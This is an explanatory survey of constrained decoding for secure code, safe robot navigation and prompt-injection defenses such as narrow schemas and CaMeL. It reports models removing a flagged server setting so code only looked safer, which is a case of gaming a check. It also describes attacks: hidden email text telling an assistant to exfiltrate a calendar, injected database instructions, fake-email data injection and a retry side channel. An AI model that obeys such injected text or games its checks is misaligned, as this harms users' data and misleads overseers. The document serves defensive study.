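Fu and colleagues used constraints to prevent common security flaws. Their benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 programming tasks in C, C++ and Python, covering 34 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog. For each task, they listed phrases the program must or must not contain. In 42 tasks, the rule was to use a safe library function, such as `snprintf` instead of `sprintf`. Other tasks required the program to validate its input or keep a user's data separate from commands. The researchers say an undergraduate security course is enough preparation for writing these rules.

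One task is to write a C function that returns the value at a position chosen by the user, or -1 if that position doesn't exist in the array. Suppose the array has ten items, numbered 0 to 9. A function that runs `return arr[i];` without checking `i` will read memory outside the array if the user enters 12. The researchers' template for this flaw is `if ({i} >= 0 && {i} < {size})`, which becomes `if (i >= 0 && i < 10)` here. A correct program runs `return arr[i];` only if that check passes and returns -1 otherwise.

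A mask that allowed only this phrase would force it into the program immediately, perhaps before the variable `i` exists. Fu and colleagues' method, Constrained Beam Sampling, instead keeps several drafts at once. At each step it samples continuations of each draft, avoiding forbidden phrases, and also makes versions that add the next token of a required phrase. It then groups the drafts by how much of the required phrase they contain and keeps the most probable ones from each group. A draft that has started the check is ranked only against drafts in its group, so it isn't dropped just because the model gave skipping the check a higher probability. The model's probabilities still influence where the check goes.

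The method doesn't always produce the required phrases. The researchers generated programs until ten met the constraints or they had made 100 attempts, so their results describe only programs that met the constraints.

They also changed how to measure success. Earlier work counted the secure programs among all the different programs that compiled. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, that measure gives 50%, although only one answer in ten is secure. It also rewards a model for writing nothing but comments. Fu and colleagues' measure, secure-pass@1, is the average over all tasks of

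programs that pass both the unit tests and the security check / programs generated.

Two static analyzers, which examine code without running it, checked the programs for security flaws, and a program failed if either analyzer reported one. SVEN, a model trained to write secure code, scored 71.9% on the old measure and 29.1% on the new one.

| Model | Correct, no constraint | Correct, constrained | Correct and secure, no constraint | Correct and secure, constrained |
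|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 61.4% | 61.1% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 77.6% | 70.8% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 78.4% | 76.2% | 50.5% | 59.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 82.2% | 72.2% | 49.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepseekCoder-33B | 80.7% | 71.9% | 46.6% | 58.0% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 81.7% | 69.8% | 49.0% | 60.9% |

With constraints, every model wrote fewer correct programs overall, but more that were both correct and secure. All six also beat GPT-4, which reached 47.5% without constraints. That comparison favors the smaller models, because a person who knew the likely flaw in each task had already chosen the constraints to prevent it. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which takes a different approach, makes the related criticism that people have to write such constraints by hand and that each one fits only a predefined case.

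A program can also contain the required phrase and still be insecure. Constraints raised the share of CodeLlama-34B's correct programs that were secure from about 60% to about 87%, but the analyzers still found flaws in the other 13%. In the array example, a model could write `if (i >= 0 && i < 10) {}`, which does nothing, and then write `return arr[i];` as before. Similarly, checking whether a pointer is null helps only if the program does it before using the pointer. A stricter rule would forbid `arr[i]` anywhere outside the check, but the decoder would then have to track the program's structure as well as its wording.

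Fu and colleagues also tried MuCoLa, which drafts the whole program at once and revises it repeatedly, so that it can check the constraints against the complete text. On StarCoder2-3B, it produced correct and secure programs 39.6% of the time, less often than the same model without constraints. The method had trouble with long phrases and small differences in punctuation, such as a square bracket in place of a round one.

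### Valid code and secure code

Mündler and colleagues' own constraint makes code valid rather than secure. It enforces TypeScript's type rules, which prevent a program from, say, using a number where it needs text. Suppose `num` is a number and the model has written `parseInt(num`. Because `parseInt` requires text, the decoder searches for operations that turn a number into text. It allows the model to continue with `.toString()` but not to close the bracket yet.

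Type errors made up about 94% of the compilation errors in the researchers' tests, and syntax errors only 6%. Type constraints reduced compilation errors by 75% on one set of problems and 52% on another. In relative terms, the share of working programs rose by 3.5% when models wrote new code and by 37% when they repaired broken code. These results don't measure security, because a program with no type errors can still paste a visitor's text into a database command, which is how many websites get hacked.

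To save time, the decoder checks only the token the model picks and tries another if that token fails, instead of computing a mask over the whole vocabulary. With Gemma 2 2B, the first choice passed 99.4% of the time. Generation still took 39% to 52% longer on average.

Some programs never reached a valid end. In one case, CodeLlama-34B tried to call `sort` on a number, which TypeScript doesn't allow. The decoder steered it to `toString`, and the model then added one text operation after another, each allowed by the type rules, without finishing the line.

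Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, found that such failures can outweigh the benefits. They repeated the TypeScript experiment with the same six models, and unconstrained generation usually produced more working programs. At a low temperature, which makes output less random, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. The researchers attribute the worse results to gaps in the checker, which rejects some valid TypeScript, such as references to functions that the program defines later. When the checker blocks the model's likely next step, the model has to use a continuation it gave a low probability, and may then produce rambling output until it runs out of time.

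The problem doesn't affect every constraint. In a separate test with a syntax checker that accepted every valid program, constraints improved the results by amounts ranging from 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. For security rules, this means that wrongly rejecting safe code limits the model's options and can also reduce the quality of the code that remains.

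A list of real software packages avoids this problem because software can check a name against it exactly. Models sometimes generate commands to install packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malware under an invented name. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors decoding to prevent models from inventing package names. In a toy list containing only "requests" and "regex", a name that begins with "re" can continue only with "q" or "g". But a rule like this guarantees only that the package exists. The list may already include a harmful package published by an attacker.

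Zhang and colleagues, who developed CodeShield, cite PackMonitor as a defensive use of constrained decoding. They also cite AgentSpec, which enforces rules on AI agents while they run, and FormalJudge, a method for overseeing agents.

### Going back to fix a line

A language model normally can't delete what it has written. If it writes an insecure line, the rest of the program builds on that line, even if the model could recognize the mistake. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this the commitment trap in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*. A mask can prevent the insecure line only if the decoder recognizes it in time.

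Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran the analyzer Semgrep after every generated line. In the version they call Steering, when Semgrep raises an alert, the software backtracks by deleting the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt, and lets the model try again. If the same alert returns, the model has to rewrite the program from the beginning, since the cause may be an earlier decision, such as the choice of package. The software backtracks at most five times. The model can ignore the warning, which doesn't mask any tokens.

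On RiskyPy, a benchmark designed to give analyzers something to flag, Steering raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. Steering used 1.7 times as many output tokens as ordinary generation. The best method that repaired finished programs reached 66.2% but used 9.8 times as many.

On a second benchmark, SecEvalPlus, the analyzers flagged too few problems to help: at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. *SPLASH* (2026) gives a general reason for such gaps. Analyzers are good at detecting dangerous code, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

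The third benchmark, BaxBench, had the opposite problem. Its tasks required a web server to accept connections from outside its own machine, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. Although the prompt told the models to put the task first, they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. This made the server unreachable, so the researchers' test attacks failed and the code could look safer without being safer. Even on RiskyPy, analyzer-based methods significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but a separate security check confirmed a significant improvement in only two. A mask based on the same analyzer would have the same blind spots, and the model could not override it.

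Stream of Revision, by Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind J-Anchor), instead trains the model to correct itself. It adds special tokens that let the model interrupt its own code, copy out the faulty passage and write a replacement. Software then makes the change before the user sees the program. While the model copies the passage, a mask allows only text that already appears in the program, so the model can't try to repair a line it never wrote. About 1,000 examples from real security fixes were enough to teach this behavior, and Yang and colleagues report that it substantially reduced vulnerabilities. The mask only restricts what the model copies, so the decision to make a correction still depends on training.

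### From a forbidden region to a mask on actions

Some robots use models that choose actions much as a language model chooses words. The model receives camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug", then scores each action on a fixed list, including moving forward and turning. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applies constrained decoding to these scores.

The rules concern where the robot is, while the model chooses only what it does. The decoder therefore needs a dynamics model, which predicts where each action will take the robot. SafeDec uses a very simple one, in which the robot has a position (x, z) and a heading θ. Moving forward a distance d takes it to

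x′ = x + d cos θ and z′ = z + d sin θ,

and turning changes only θ. This ignores momentum, slipping wheels and anything else that might push the robot off course.

The operator writes the rules in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for describing how measured quantities may change over time. In the formulas below, R is a region on the map, G means "at all times", U means "until", and ¬ means "not".

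| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | G(¬R) | Never enter R |
| Ordering | G(¬R₂) or (¬R₂ U R₁) | Stay out of R₂ until you have visited R₁ |
| No return | G(R₀ ⇒ G(¬R₀ ⇒ G ¬R₀)) | Once you leave R₀, never go back |
| Geofence | G(R₁ or R₂ or …) | Always stay inside a permitted region |

At each step, the decoder predicts the result of every action, adds it to the robot's path so far and checks the whole path against the rule. In the strict version of SafeDec, any action that would break the rule gets a logit of minus infinity. The soft version uses robustness, a number r that is positive when the path obeys the rule and negative when it doesn't. For avoidance, r can be the distance to the edge of the forbidden region. The new logit for action i is

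z′ᵢ = zᵢ + β × exp(α × rᵢ), where α and β set the strength.

Suppose the robot faces a forbidden region 15 centimeters away, and each forward step covers 20 centimeters. Moving forward would take it 5 centimeters inside, so r is -0.05. Turning would leave it where it is, so r is 0.15. With α = 10 and β = 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Action | No constraint | Strict mask | Soft penalty |
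|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Turn left | 15% | 75% | 69% |
| Turn right | 5% | 25% | 23% |

The soft version leaves an 8% chance of breaking the rule. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the dynamics model is only approximate. A step that looks slightly unsafe may be safe in reality, and a robot that can still take it is less likely to get stuck.

### What the rules cost the robot

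Kapoor and colleagues tested three navigation models, SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer, in simulated homes with randomly placed regions. They ran about 200 episodes for each combination of model, rule and method. They also tried a conventional filter, which lets the model choose an action and replaces an unsafe choice with a default such as turning in place. The table gives averages over the three models and the first three rules above.

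| Method | Episodes that obeyed the rule | Episodes that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 76.8% | 80.9% |
| Filter | 100% | 71.3% |
| Strict mask | 100% | 73.9% |
| Soft penalty | 91.6% | 78.4% |

The strict mask was as safe as the filter and completed slightly more tasks, because the model's own scores still determine which of the permitted actions is taken. In a video on the project page, *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, the mask keeps a robot out of a room, so it takes another route and finds the apple it was looking for elsewhere.

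Constraints can also reduce violations in a model already trained for safety. SafeVLA, which was trained to avoid fragile and dangerous objects, had an average safety cost of 0.205 (lower means fewer violations). The strict mask reduced this cost to 0.015, while task success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%.

The perfect score for rule-following depends on these robots' ability to turn in place, which nearly always leaves them a permitted action. A fast vehicle might not have one. If it needs two meters to stop and the forbidden region is one meter ahead, every action breaks the rule, and the decoder should have intervened earlier. Checking one step ahead can't prevent this, just as it can't prevent a language model from producing a partial text with no valid ending.

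SafeDec also needs the robot's exact position, but rule-following declined only slightly when the researchers added small random errors to the robot's movements, about 1 centimeter and 1 degree per step. They did not test the method on a physical robot.

### Safe actions that lead nowhere

A robot can follow every rule and still reach a state from which it will never finish its task. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call this a safe dead end in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. They adapted SafeDec's soft version to a benchmark in which robots find, pick up and fetch objects. The method cut the safety cost by 36% to 88%, but task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Episodes also became shorter, so part of the apparent safety gain may come from robots stopping early and having less time to hit anything.

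The exact remedy resembles the correction for masking's distortion described in the first section. In its simplest form, the decoder would multiply each action's probability by the chance that the robot then completes the task safely. Calculating that chance exactly would mean following every possible future, including how the world responds. Nguyen and colleagues' practical method, VICS-G, instead reranks the alternatives only when there is a rough sign of trouble, such as a move that has just failed, and leaves most of the model's choices alone. Across six settings, it reduced the safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% compared with the original model, and task success never fell by more than 2.5 percentage points. However, it usually prevented less harm than the SafeDec-style decoder.

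They also tested a version that searches ahead. At one point in an episode, it simulates four possible futures for each of up to three actions and picks the action that most often leads to a safe finish. On one fetching task, this raised the share of episodes that succeeded without any safety cost from 27.9% to 30.2%. The gain is small, and a real robot would need an accurate simulator of its surroundings to achieve it.

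*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) tries to preserve the model's abilities in a different way, by calculating the smallest change to the action probabilities that achieves a required level of compliance with the rule.

### Hazards outside the rule

None of these methods helps with a danger that the operator didn't describe. The guarantee "remains relative to the encoded constraint and interface", according to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues assume that roboticists write the rules, and acknowledge that this can be difficult.

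A language model can translate an ordinary instruction into a formal rule, but it may mistranslate it. Wu, Xiong and colleagues generate several translations, group those that mean the same thing and use the version with the most votes. Constrained decoding then makes the robot's overall plan follow that rule, one level above SafeDec, which constrains individual movements. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but it won't help if the model misunderstands the instruction in the same way each time.

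*STeP* (2026) also derives rules from language, but it enforces them through planning and monitoring instead of a mask. In simulated tasks with extra requirements, the system completed the task and met every requirement in 80% of runs, and broke at least one requirement in the rest. Two alternatives completed the task and met every requirement in 14% and 20% of runs.

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (2026) that robots need several layers of context-aware safeguards, because people can trick them into unsafe actions. A rule that only keeps a robot out of certain areas captures little of that context. For example, a robot that stays out of the stairwell can still carry a pot of boiling water past a child in the kitchen.

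## Schemas that limit what an injected instruction can do

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. OpenAI gives the example of an email that tricks an agent into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them with the attacker.

In most of the earlier cases, the attacker called the model and wrote the output rules. When an attacker instead emails an agent, they control only part of the input, and the agent's developer writes the rules. The developer can therefore use a narrow schema to limit what the model can pass on after reading hostile text, even if the model follows that text fully.

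### Two models and 1,460 messages

Suppose a company builds an assistant that updates a user's calendar from incoming email. One model, the reader, receives a single email and has no tools. Its output schema has two fields. "Label" is an enum of "invitation", "change", "cancellation" and "other", and "date" is an enum of the next 365 days. A second model, the scheduler, can read and edit the calendar, but it receives only the reader's two values, not the email itself.

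An email invites the user to a planning meeting on December 14, 2026. At the bottom, in white letters on a white background, it tells any AI assistant to send the week's calendar to an outside address. The reader may ignore this or fall for it completely. Either way, it has no means of sending anything, and the mask allows only answers such as:

`{"label": "invitation", "date": "2026-12-14"}`

Four labels and 365 dates give 1,460 possible messages, or log₂ 1,460 ≈ 10.5 bits. None of them contains an email address or a request to send something. The developer could check all of them before the first email arrives.

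The protection comes from limiting the messages. Ordinary code could do that too by discarding any answer that isn't on the list, so the mask mainly avoids retries. The developer should check the answer in code anyway, because refusals and cut-off answers can break the schema. An attacker could try to provoke a refusal, which is free text from a model that has just read the attacker's email. If the software forwards that text to the scheduler, messages are no longer limited to the list.

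### Adding one free text field

Now the developer adds a "note" field for details such as the meeting's topic and allows 100 characters of free text. With 95 printable characters, the note can hold 95¹⁰⁰ different messages, or about 657 bits. That is enough for a sentence telling the scheduler to add an outside guest to every meeting, and the JSON containing it is still valid. The reader still has no tools, but the scheduler does, and it now reads text that the attacker may have dictated.

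A field can carry a lot of information without being dangerous. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) describes a similar scheduling agent whose reader returns a list of one-hour slots from a single week. If the week has 63 slots and each can appear once, the list can carry 63 bits, six times as much as the label and date. But no list reads as a command, because the developer chose every string that can appear in it.

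Jacob and colleagues let only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and enums pass from the reader to the model with tools. They also limit the length of lists, so that an attacker can't use one to encode a message. It would make sense to limit the size of numbers too, since a long enough number can encode a sentence.

The agent can still use free text as long as the scheduler never reads it. The reader stores the meeting's description in a variable, and the description goes into the calendar entry without passing through the scheduler's prompt. The user will still read the description, so a phishing link in it could reach them.

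### False values in the right format

Suppose the email gives December 15 for a meeting that is really on December 14. Both dates are in the enum, so the wrong one passes and the scheduler books it. The sender can cause this without an injection, just by lying about the date.

The label can do more damage. If an attacker gets the reader to return "cancellation" with the date of a board meeting, the scheduler may delete that meeting. Of the 1,460 messages, 365 are cancellations. A schema can't detect a false cancellation, but a permission check might. The software could let an email cancel only meetings that the same sender proposed, and take the sender's address from the mail server rather than from the reader.

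Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception of this kind. They tested it against injected commands in three applications, using GPT-4o for shopping and scheduling and GPT-5.2 for fixing bugs.

| Application | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted types | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
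| Scheduling by email | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

In the shopping test, the reader reduced each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, and the agent used the median scores to choose a product. In both shopping and scheduling, the model with tools needed only a few simple facts, so the restriction did not hurt performance. A bug report is harder to compress. The reader could return a category from a list of about fifty, file and line numbers, and a few other coded details, but not the reporter's explanation. The agent fixed about a third fewer bugs under this restriction.

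Each application faced one fixed injection with a single goal, such as creating an extra file. Getting the bug-fixing agent to edit the wrong lines would not have counted as a success. The zeros therefore show that the injected commands didn't get through, but they don't measure how much harm a misleading list of line numbers could do.

### Two designs from 2025

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build agents that follow the general rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They support these designs with ten case studies rather than benchmark tests.

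One pattern gives each document to a separate model whose output is tightly restricted. If a user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounting department, one model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An instruction injected into a file can cause that file to be wrongly included, but its author could have done the same with a fake invoice. The instruction can't affect how the other models classify the other files. Reading one email at a time protects the calendar assistant in the same way.

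In another pattern, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

Debenedetti and colleagues turned such a plan into a program in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how the parts of CaMeL work together:

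- A planning model sees the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python.
- A quarantined model without tools extracts structured values from untrusted text when the program calls for them.
- An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and attaches labels to the values, which it uses to track where information may go.
- Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies, which are themselves short Python functions.

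A schema plays only a small part in this. It can fix the type of the extracted value, but even a free-text value can't change the program, because the planning model never receives it. The labels and policies address a different problem, in which the program is correct but an attacker has influenced the data it uses.

### What each layer contributes

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested JSON formatting and isolation separately. Cheng and Tsao ran GPT-5-mini on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, and used attacks from Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, in which attackers write emails to make an assistant send unauthorized messages. Of 22,899 distinct attacks, 649 succeeded against a single agent with no added defense. Cheng and Tsao then ran those 649 against three defended versions.

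| Defense | Successful attacks | Share of the 649 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON summary, one agent with tools | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate reader and actor, no JSON | 2 | 0.31% |
| Separate reader and actor, with JSON | 0 | 0% |

Most of the protection came from isolation. In the first version, the model that read the hostile email could also send email, so restricting the format of its summary couldn't stop it from acting directly. The schema was also wide, allowing free text in the summary and the action items. In the full system, 63.7% of the injections left traces in the JSON that reached the second model, which happened not to act on them. A narrow schema would have kept out any text the developer hadn't approved.

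The figures probably overstate how well all three defenses work. Cheng and Tsao chose attacks that had already worked once, and some might have failed on a second try even with no defense. They also didn't test attacks written to survive a JSON summary.

Data-flow tracking matters most for false values. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks that contain no instruction. The body of an email might include punctuation and field names that make it look as if a second email begins there, from a sender the user trusts. A conventional program would treat all of this as body text, but a language model may process it as a separate email. The imitation needn't be exact, since attacks on GPT-5.2 still worked 38.8% of the time with dollar signs in place of quotation marks. Constrained decoding doesn't prevent this error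 because it controls only the structure of the model's output, not how the model interprets its input.

Choi and colleagues ran 108 of these false-data attacks on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With no added defense, the attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary injected instructions. CaMeL's isolation without policies cut the false-data success rate to 25.0%. The quarantined model couldn't call a tool, but it still extracted the wrong values, and the program used them.

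| Defense | False-data attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes attached to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Permission rules for tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with its strictest tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Only strict tracking stopped every attack, but it also kept the agent from completing most of its harmless tasks. Under CaMeL's normal tracking, 23.1% of attacks succeeded, only slightly fewer than with isolation alone. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that dropped a value's label when the quarantined model extracted that value.

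Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) also found, in *The LLMbda Calculus*, that turning on CaMeL's security policies halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, which runs on an interpreter with a machine-checked security proof, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters.

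Garby and colleagues also found a leak that shows a small channel isn't always safe. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside a retry loop that the tracking doesn't cover. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and an attacker who can cause enough retries can learn the whole secret. The calendar assistant could have a similar weakness, because its schema limits what each email can put in but not what the replies reveal. If the assistant accepts invitations for free days and declines the rest, a sender could learn which days of the year are free by sending 365 invitations.

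### Free text between secure agents

Isolation can also fail when agents hand work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider as well.

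The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their plans. But the coordinator inserted the summary into a sentence addressed to the messaging agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's planning model therefore read the injection and added the extra email to its program. The same failure occurred with the free text note in the calendar example, except that the injected text was in a JSON field instead of a sentence.

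The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. In multi-CaMeL, one argument holds the instruction and another holds the data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's planning model is never given the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this design against 949 attacks per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
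|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models resist this benchmark's injections so well that it can hardly measure a defense's effect any more. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested, so GPT-5.5's score of zero doesn't mean it is immune.

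These tests used no policies, so they also show the effect of isolation alone. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Separating instructions from data lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Better models seem to be better at planning around data they can't access.

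### Strict tools in current APIs

A developer can build the calendar assistant's schema with the enums and strict tools that OpenAI and Anthropic already offer. But the companies' examples are meant to produce tidy data, and most of their fields would let an injection through. In OpenAI's calendar example, the event's name, date and participants are all free text. Anthropic's example extracts a name, an address and a product from an email as free text, and restricts only the field for whether the sender wants a demonstration to true or false.

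Anthropic's flight-search tool is closer to a narrow schema. It requires a date in a standard format and a passenger count from a list of 1 to 10, but the destination is free text. A strict date field accepts any date, including past ones, so the calendar assistant lists its 365 dates as an enum.

Strict mode also doesn't check whether a call is a good idea. A search for ten passengers is as valid as a search for one, and a payment to the wrong account can have a correctly formatted account number. Deciding which calls to allow requires a policy based on the user's request, the source of each value and the consequences of a mistake. For consequential actions, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider asking the user to confirm, but warn that a tired user may approve anything.

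Some of the agents most exposed to hostile text can't use strict mode, because Anthropic rejects it for its computer-use and browser toolsets. Choi and colleagues got Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity to click on elements the attacker chose, and tricked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI into trusting an attacker's comment or fake review. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

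OpenAI describes a layered defense that includes training models to ignore injected instructions, scanning for attacks, checking links and running code in isolation. These measures suit a general assistant, which has to read and write ordinary prose. In a specialized application, where the developer knows in advance which few facts the second model will need, messages between models can be limited to those facts.

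### Who writes the schema

The calendar example assumes that the developer chose the four labels. Suppose an outside tool server supplies the schema instead, and one of the labels is an attacker's sentence telling the scheduler to share the calendar. Four labels and 365 dates still give 1,460 possible messages, so the capacity is still 10.5 bits. But the mask now guarantees that the reader can reproduce the attacker's command exactly.

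The scheduler can be at risk before anyone calls the tool. Anthropic puts a tool's schema and any sample inputs in Claude's prompt, so whoever writes the schema also writes text that the model reads before deciding what to do. Zhang and colleagues raised a similar concern about harmful strings in schemas from outside servers.

None of the designs described here was built for this case. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted information, Choi and colleagues assume that the tools are honest, and Jacob and colleagues rely on the developer to vet every permitted string. A developer who connects an agent to an outside server can justify that trust by reviewing the server's schemas once, keeping a copy, and blocking any later change until someone has read it.

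Lists that software generates from live data need the same care. If a developer lets the reader choose from the titles of meetings already in the calendar, anyone who can send the user an invitation can add a value to the list by choosing the invitation's title. Numbering the meetings and letting the reader return only a number would keep the title out of the message, although the scheduler might still read it in the calendar.
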